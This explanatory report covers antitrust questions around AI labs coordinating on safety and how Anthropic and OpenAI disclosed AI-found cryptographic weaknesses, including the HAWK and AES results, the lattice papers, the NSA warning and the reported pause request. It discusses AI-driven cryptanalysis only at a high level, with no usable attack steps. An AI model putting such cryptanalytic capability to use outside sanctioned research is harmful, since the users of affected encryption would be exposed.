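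In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities but notes that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors that might have helped, and a July 2026 commentary, *The “Safety” Cartel*, observed that nothing had replaced them.

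The dispute became much more public in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that he wanted a narrow antitrust waiver that would let labs coordinate on safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspected that the companies wanted protection from new competitors. "That sure sounds like moat digging," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already permits legitimate safety work.

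OpenAI's Chris Lehane partly agreed with the sceptics. He said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. His account suggests that labs can cooperate to some extent without new legislation, although it wouldn't protect them in court. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 21 September 2026) described a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The accusation is unproven, but the suit shows that the legal risk is real.

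Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already proposed an exemption in July, in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would protect companies that share information about specified AI risks, including distillation by foreign adversaries, help with making weapons, and loss of control. The sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), names the Forum as one of the channels the bill would cover and Google as a supporter.

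The bill would also let companies agree to delay a release or limit a model's development. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they wouldn't have to wait for its approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The government could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

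These are meaningful limits, but the bill has two weaknesses. Its explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets applies to information sharing but not to coordinated delays. Companies that agreed on a delay would still have to show that security was their purpose, but a ban covering both would be clearer. The bill would also keep the notices from the public, so customers might never learn why several companies had postponed their models at once. Whether labs needed an exemption was still open enough by November 2026 that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors to debate it.

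### Legal protection in exchange for open weights

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* that labs using an antitrust exemption commit in return to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The labs could then cooperate against theft and misuse of their best models, and everyone else would get free models to build on.

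The institute's main concern is competition with China. It cites Hugging Face figures that put Chinese models at 41% of open-weight downloads on the platform in the year to February 2026, and American models at 36.5%. It argues that developers can't plan around American models because companies release them voluntarily and irregularly.

The proposal would compensate the people whom a private agreement excludes, and the independent evaluation would provide an outside check that neither Meta nor DeepSeek accepts under its own release policy. But a schedule creates pressure to approve models on time, and a mistake would be permanent. The rules would also have to let a lab keep its legal protection when a model fails the evaluation, because otherwise the lab would have a reason to choose a lenient evaluator.

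Having to publish weights in return for the exemption would also burden some labs much more than others. Meta and OpenAI already publish the weights of some models, while Anthropic's business depends on keeping its weights private. A lab in that position might give up the exemption and share fewer warnings. The institute itself calls the range of suitable models narrow, because they must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

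### People outside the channel

The simplest objection to the Forum is that most of the people affected by AI aren't in it. If six of the ten labs in the earlier example consulted one another and never made a mistake, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one of the other four would release the dangerous model. An agreement that leaves out Chinese developers and most makers of open-weight models can therefore solve only part of the problem.

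Excluded companies may also suffer commercially. Members can fix a jailbreak that a smaller competitor hasn't heard about, then advertise their models as safer. *The “Safety” Cartel* makes the related point that a company that helps set shared safety standards can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. Hanley and Rao are harsher in the Washington Monthly, where the summary of their *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

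Academics lose the chance to check the findings or work on a remedy. The commenter who asked about enforcement nevertheless thought that company lawyers and press officers might let researchers privately show other labs sensitive safety work that they would never let them publish. This would be an improvement if Google or OpenAI was going to suppress a paper anyway, but a loss if the company had been willing to publish it and now found it easier to tell only five competitors.

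The public faces a similar problem with incidents. In its May document, the Forum says joining a sharing scheme shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report to the government, because companies would then share less. This is reasonable for a near miss or an early warning, but telling competitors about a serious incident doesn't replace telling the authorities, who can protect people the companies don't serve.

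The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and is exploring exchanges with governments. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Labs can also share directly without waiting for the Forum, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they took their cryptographic findings to outside experts and the government. Some cooperation may become more exclusive than the Forum. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that those three companies planned to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

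## Anthropic and OpenAI's cryptographic findings: experts and government told first

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and lets a computer check who sent them. Banks, browsers and armies rely on the same few methods, so when an AI lab finds a weakness in one of them, warning its competitors isn't enough. In 2026 Anthropic showed some of its findings to outside cryptographers before publishing them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reported other findings to the US government.

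On 30 November Anthropic published four papers, one of which describes a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack does not endanger anything in use. Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today, which they have not published. People confused these weaknesses with the published attack that autumn.

### HAWK and AES in July 2026

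Anthropic had already disclosed two cryptographic results in July, which were simpler to handle.

The first concerned HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or software update. HAWK is a post-quantum scheme, meaning that it is designed to withstand quantum computers, which use quantum physics to calculate. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the signatures and key exchanges in use today, though nobody has built one that large. HAWK was one of nine more post-quantum signature schemes that NIST, the US standards body, was considering. The Hacker News (2026) notes that it was the only one based on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

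Earlier researchers had proved that someone who could efficiently find a certain symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not shown whether anyone could find it, which Claude Mythos Preview then did. Anthropic concluded that HAWK would need keys twice as long to stay as secure, which removed much of the reason for choosing it. For HAWK-256, a small version that serves as a target for attackers, the company estimated that recovering a key would take 2^38 steps instead of 2^64, about 67 million times fewer.

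The second result concerned AES, the standard way to scramble data once two computers share a key. AES-128 uses ten rounds of scrambling, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the model's attack on a seven-round version was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. The attack does not break the full ten-round version. According to the security company Qrypt, each line of research cost about $100,000 in computing, and the person running the HAWK work was not a lattice expert.

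Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its findings in June, gave government and industry advance copies, and published on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours later. Qtonic Quantum, another security vendor, points out that the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics.

HAWK was an easy case because one team was responsible for it, nobody depended on it yet, and withdrawing it solved the problem. The attack was also easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that when an attack recovers real keys within hours, the finder can send the code to anyone who doubts it. A modest speed-up like the one for AES is harder to confirm, and AI models are better at producing results that only look real than real ones. Anthropic's researchers spent weeks validating the July findings.

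### Why the custom for software fits cryptography badly

In software, coordinated disclosure usually involves a single vendor. The researcher privately sends the vendor enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and the two agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. Without a deadline, the vendor could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and would have less reason to fix it.

Someone who finds a weakness in a widely used cryptographic method has no single vendor to report it to, because thousands of companies have built the method into their products. In MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the security company QuSecure says that many applications and devices carry their own copy, which somebody has to update separately. If the finder told all of these companies in confidence, the weakness would soon become public.

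Replacement also takes years. Under a US government plan from June 2026, agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The rest have until 2035. Owners of some equipment may be unable to change how it checks signatures after they buy it, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, and would then have to replace the hardware. The new methods also send more data. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, calculate that two computers must exchange 2,272 bytes to agree on a key with a common lattice method, compared with 64 bytes with a modern pre-quantum method.

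Even a perfect replacement doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied. Intelligence agencies can store encrypted data now and read it when they learn how, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and switches to new encryption in 2030. A record it sent in 2029 needs protection until 2049, but anyone who copied it still has the version with the old encryption.

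Finally, a warning can help attackers. Suppose a hostile government has ten cryptographic methods to examine, only one of them is weak, and its experts need a year for each. If they choose the order at random, they will take 5.5 years on average to find the weak one. If a public warning narrows the list to two, the average falls to 1.5 years. Attackers can learn even from a vague announcement that the search is worth funding. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

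A 90-day disclosure deadline would expose users long before they could switch, but keeping quiet indefinitely would leave them with no reason to hurry. The best compromise is to publish the remedy and withhold the weakness, which works only if a remedy exists. One existed for the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the government, because NIST had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024.

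### What the lattice papers show

Anyone can see which grid point on a sheet of graph paper is closest to a pencil mark. In hundreds of dimensions, finding the closest point is extremely hard without a convenient description of the grid. Roughly speaking, the owner of a lattice key keeps that description secret and publishes an inconvenient one.

Two of NIST's 2024 standards depend on problems of this kind. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Both use module lattices, which have an additional repeating structure. This structure makes keys shorter and calculations faster, but cryptographers have long had to consider whether it might also help an attacker.

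Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster once the lattice is large enough. Such an algorithm can be useless in practice if the lattices in use are too small. In an invented example, the old method might take 2^(n/4) steps for a lattice of size n, and the new one 2^((log₂ n)^3).

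| Size of the lattice | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^256 steps | 2^1000 steps |
| 8,192 | 2^2048 steps | 2^2197 steps |
| 16,384 | 2^4096 steps | 2^2744 steps |

At the smallest size, the new method is far slower than the old one. It becomes faster at some size above 8,192, where both would take far longer than the age of the universe. Mathematicians call such an algorithm "galactic", and Anthropic used the word in the title of its paper, *Galactic quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral and module lattices*. "Quasi-polynomial" describes the kind of growth shown in the right-hand column, which is much slower than exponential growth once the numbers are large.

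The real attack is just as impractical. Independent reviewers told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that it would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, the basic units of such a machine. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. At the key sizes people use, Anthropic found its method far slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026) explains that the attack also does not affect RSA or elliptic curves, the older methods that protect most websites.

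The result matters in the long term because engineers usually respond to better attacks by making keys longer. In the invented example, a lattice 16 times as large multiplies the old method's exponent by 16 but the new method's by less than three. If something similar holds for the real standards, longer keys would add much less protection against quantum computers than the standards' designers believed. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the family that includes module lattices. Its three other papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

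Outside experts differed mostly about the future. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told NPR he was concerned that technology would eventually be able to exploit the weakness, given how quickly AI is advancing in mathematics. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT saw no reason to panic. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, said in an interview covered by the Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that companies that stopped moving to the new standards would be left with methods like RSA, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. Continuing the move is therefore the better choice for now, even for someone who shares Aaronson's concern.

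### From a workshop to a public alarm

Anthropic's draft reached about 20 leading cryptographers on 15 November, the night before a two-day workshop at MIT. According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*, an Anthropic employee who had declined an invitation posted the 283-page document in the group's Slack channel and asked people to share it only with close collaborators. The attendees spent the night trying to find out whether it was an emergency.

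Some of them then formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, to respond when Anthropic published. Anthropic also gave a draft to the US government. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a Cornell computer scientist in the group, told CNN that the publication date kept shifting and that the paper seemed likely to "drop" at any moment.

By late November people on social media were claiming that Anthropic had broken RSA-2048, a form of RSA used across the internet. An Anthropic engineer posted the review group's name on X with a link to its website, cirg.org, which contained little except a promise of a statement. About seven hours later the engineer said he was "just posting the link". On Sunday 29 November Elon Musk, who had nearly 240 million followers, replied to a post about the rumour that he had heard it from a few people.

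Anthropic made no formal statement until Monday 30 November, when it published the papers and wrote on X that they had no practical consequences for today's security systems. The review group released its assessment shortly afterwards. It expected others to improve the attack soon, and said the important question was whether an improved attack could extend to the standards people use. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group advised organisations to keep adopting post-quantum cryptography and to use hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both.

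A hybrid helps most when the two schemes rely on different mathematics. If each has an independent 5% chance of failing within ten years, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If one discovery would break both, the hybrid is no safer than either scheme alone. This is why the group also asked NIST to standardise more varied methods, even if they were somewhat less efficient.

### The weaknesses that remain secret

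Two days after the papers came out, the US government issued a separate and much more serious warning. The NSA, which protects America's secret communications and intercepts foreign ones, said in a joint statement with CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the Office of the National Cyber Director that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

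That wording could describe a threat that is immediate for a few targets, or one that is widespread but some years away. The agencies did not say which methods were weak. Separately, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

| 2026 | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The months before December | | Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and report them to the government |
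| 15 November | A draft reaches the MIT workshop group | |
| 28–29 November | The review group appears online as rumours about RSA spread | |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers, and the review group publishes its assessment | |
| 2 December | | The NSA issues its warning, and three government bodies publish a joint statement |
| 3 December | | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked both companies to pause their research |
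| 5 December | The companies say the papers are unrelated to the weaknesses they reported | The companies confirm that they found the weaknesses |

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noticed two signs that the NSA's warning wasn't a response to the lattice papers, though many people took it as one because the two announcements came so close together. The NSA referred to several companies, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. The agency would be unlikely to tell everyone to switch to ML-KEM, one of those standards, if it were worried about it.

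Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI removed most of the doubt in a joint statement on 5 December. Each company had independently discovered flaws in some methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had always existed, and NIST's post-quantum standards don't have them. The companies said they had reported the flaws promptly and had since been consulting the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

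Outsiders therefore cannot check the weaknesses, but Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. He also said there was no immediate danger. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That was a fair account of the public evidence, but the most relevant evidence had not been released.

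The NSA's guidance gives everyone, including adversaries, some clues about the findings, as any useful guidance would. The agency tells operators of national security systems to remove several cryptographic methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin stress that the NSA does not describe these methods as broken, and that none was approved for such systems anyway. The agency also allows 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure where there is no better option, which suggests that RSA is not completely broken.

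The government and the companies accepted this drawback to prompt people to act. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, finishing the critical systems first. Cloudflare has also moved its target to 2027, according to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026). These earlier deadlines are better evidence of concern than a press release, because changing cryptography early is expensive. But large technology companies can switch much faster than power stations or hospitals can.

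### The reported request to pause research

On 3 December the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the request came before the rumours about RSA and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it. Cornelißen adds that OpenAI had reportedly already isolated its cryptography research.

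The companies did not mention the request in their joint statement. The closest they came to answering it was citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also argued that testing unreleased models for these abilities gives defenders time by finding weaknesses early. The companies seem to be refusing to stop the work altogether, but they could still limit it to a small team.

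The case for a pause is reasonable. Each new weakness is another secret that the companies must protect until the world replaces the method, and a thief could steal several at once. Ordinary software flaws need to stay secret only until users install the patch. The NSA also seems to want such work done somewhere, since the New York Times reported that the agency has spent months testing cryptographic standards with AI and keeping the results to itself.

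The case against a pause depends on how soon others will find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third company could. It would be stronger evidence if they had found the same ones, but they have not said whether they did. Hedlin cited an estimate that open models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. If the gap is similar in mathematics, a pause at two American companies would gain much less time than the government has allowed for its migration.

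The NSA also has mixed interests, since it intercepts messages and could benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. In December it urged everyone to abandon the weak methods, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to exploit them. But if a small team reported mainly to the NSA, outsiders would depend on the agency to keep issuing warnings. Congress could provide some oversight. On 30 November, two members asked the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee to arrange a classified briefing with both companies and several government bodies.

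### Criticism of how Anthropic shared the papers

Security staff outside the companies were angriest about the lattice papers, the less dangerous of the two matters. Kostas Chalkias, a co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, complained that people had lost two nights' sleep, written contingency plans and paid consultants while Anthropic let the rumours continue. James Lyne, who runs the SANS Institute, a security research and training company, told CNN that AI labs should have been quicker to deny that encryption was dead. But he thought the disclosure to government was how such things should work.

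Some critics object to the secrecy itself. Nobody could use the attack, so Anthropic could have posted the draft publicly on 15 November for every cryptographer to examine. Public review worked in 2024, when a researcher named Chen publicly claimed a quantum attack on lattice problems and reviewers quickly found a fatal mistake in the ninth step. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) praised this as peer review working properly.

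Open publication can cause alarm too. In August 2026 another researcher claimed a fast quantum solution to a related problem, and people "freaked out" for about a week before the claim appeared to fail, according to Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*. Worried people could read that claim, whereas in November they were guessing about a document that only a few specialists had seen.

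Anthropic had good reasons for a short private review, and fifteen days is not long for 283 pages of new mathematics. The paper was long and surprising, and it came from an AI model, so there was a real chance of a convincing mistake. Experts also needed a night's work to establish that the attack was harmless in practice, and Anthropic could not be certain beforehand that none of them would see a way to make it practical. The review let an independent group publish its own assessment on the same day as the papers, so nobody had to rely on the company's description.

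The informality is much harder to defend. Anthropic had approached the people responsible for HAWK and coordinated the release with them. For the lattice papers, an employee posted the draft in a chat channel, and the recipients didn't know when they could talk about it. Setting a date and preparing a statement would have taken almost no effort. The review group made matters worse by putting up a nearly empty website, which one member later called "kind of dumb".

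Anthropic may have stayed silent because it had found a weakness in cryptography people use, which critics could not have known in November. If it had truthfully said that the lattice papers had nothing to do with RSA, reporters would have asked whether it had found any other weakness. When a company denies every false rumour and declines to comment on the true ones, people can soon tell which are true. Anthropic has not said that this was its reason. It could still have described the lattice papers accurately and refused all questions about other work, as companies often do.

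### Access to models and failed attacks

Christopher Peikert, a lattice cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of the review group, wants AI labs to give outside cryptographers access to their models and to publish the attacks that failed. The group as a whole urged labs to work with the wider cryptographic community.

Cryptographers trust a method largely because many capable people have tried and failed to break it, so failed attacks are useful evidence. Suppose a scheme has a 10% chance of containing a hidden weakness. If an AI model that would find such a weakness 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If the model would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. Labs would therefore have to report how hard they tried, as well as what they tried, for readers to judge how much a failed attack matters.

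Publishing every failed attempt to break a cryptographic method would conflict with keeping the December weaknesses secret. If Anthropic listed all the widely used methods its models had failed to break, anyone could look for the ones missing from the list. The companies have already published a limited result of this kind, that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. People need to know this before they switch to those standards.

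Access is also becoming harder for outsiders to get. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A university cryptographer testing a method makes the same requests as an attacker, so the safeguards may block both unless the companies vet researchers, as Anthropic does for Mythos. Each line of research costs around $100,000, so many academics would also need free computing. In July Anthropic released CryptanalysisBench, which lets researchers measure how well models attack cryptography, but it doesn't give them access to unreleased models.

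Labs could start with schemes that nobody uses yet. A lab could agree with NIST to attack every remaining signature candidate, spend a stated amount on each and publish all the results on a fixed date, after warning the designers. A gap in the published results would endanger no one, and a failed scheme could be withdrawn as easily as HAWK was.
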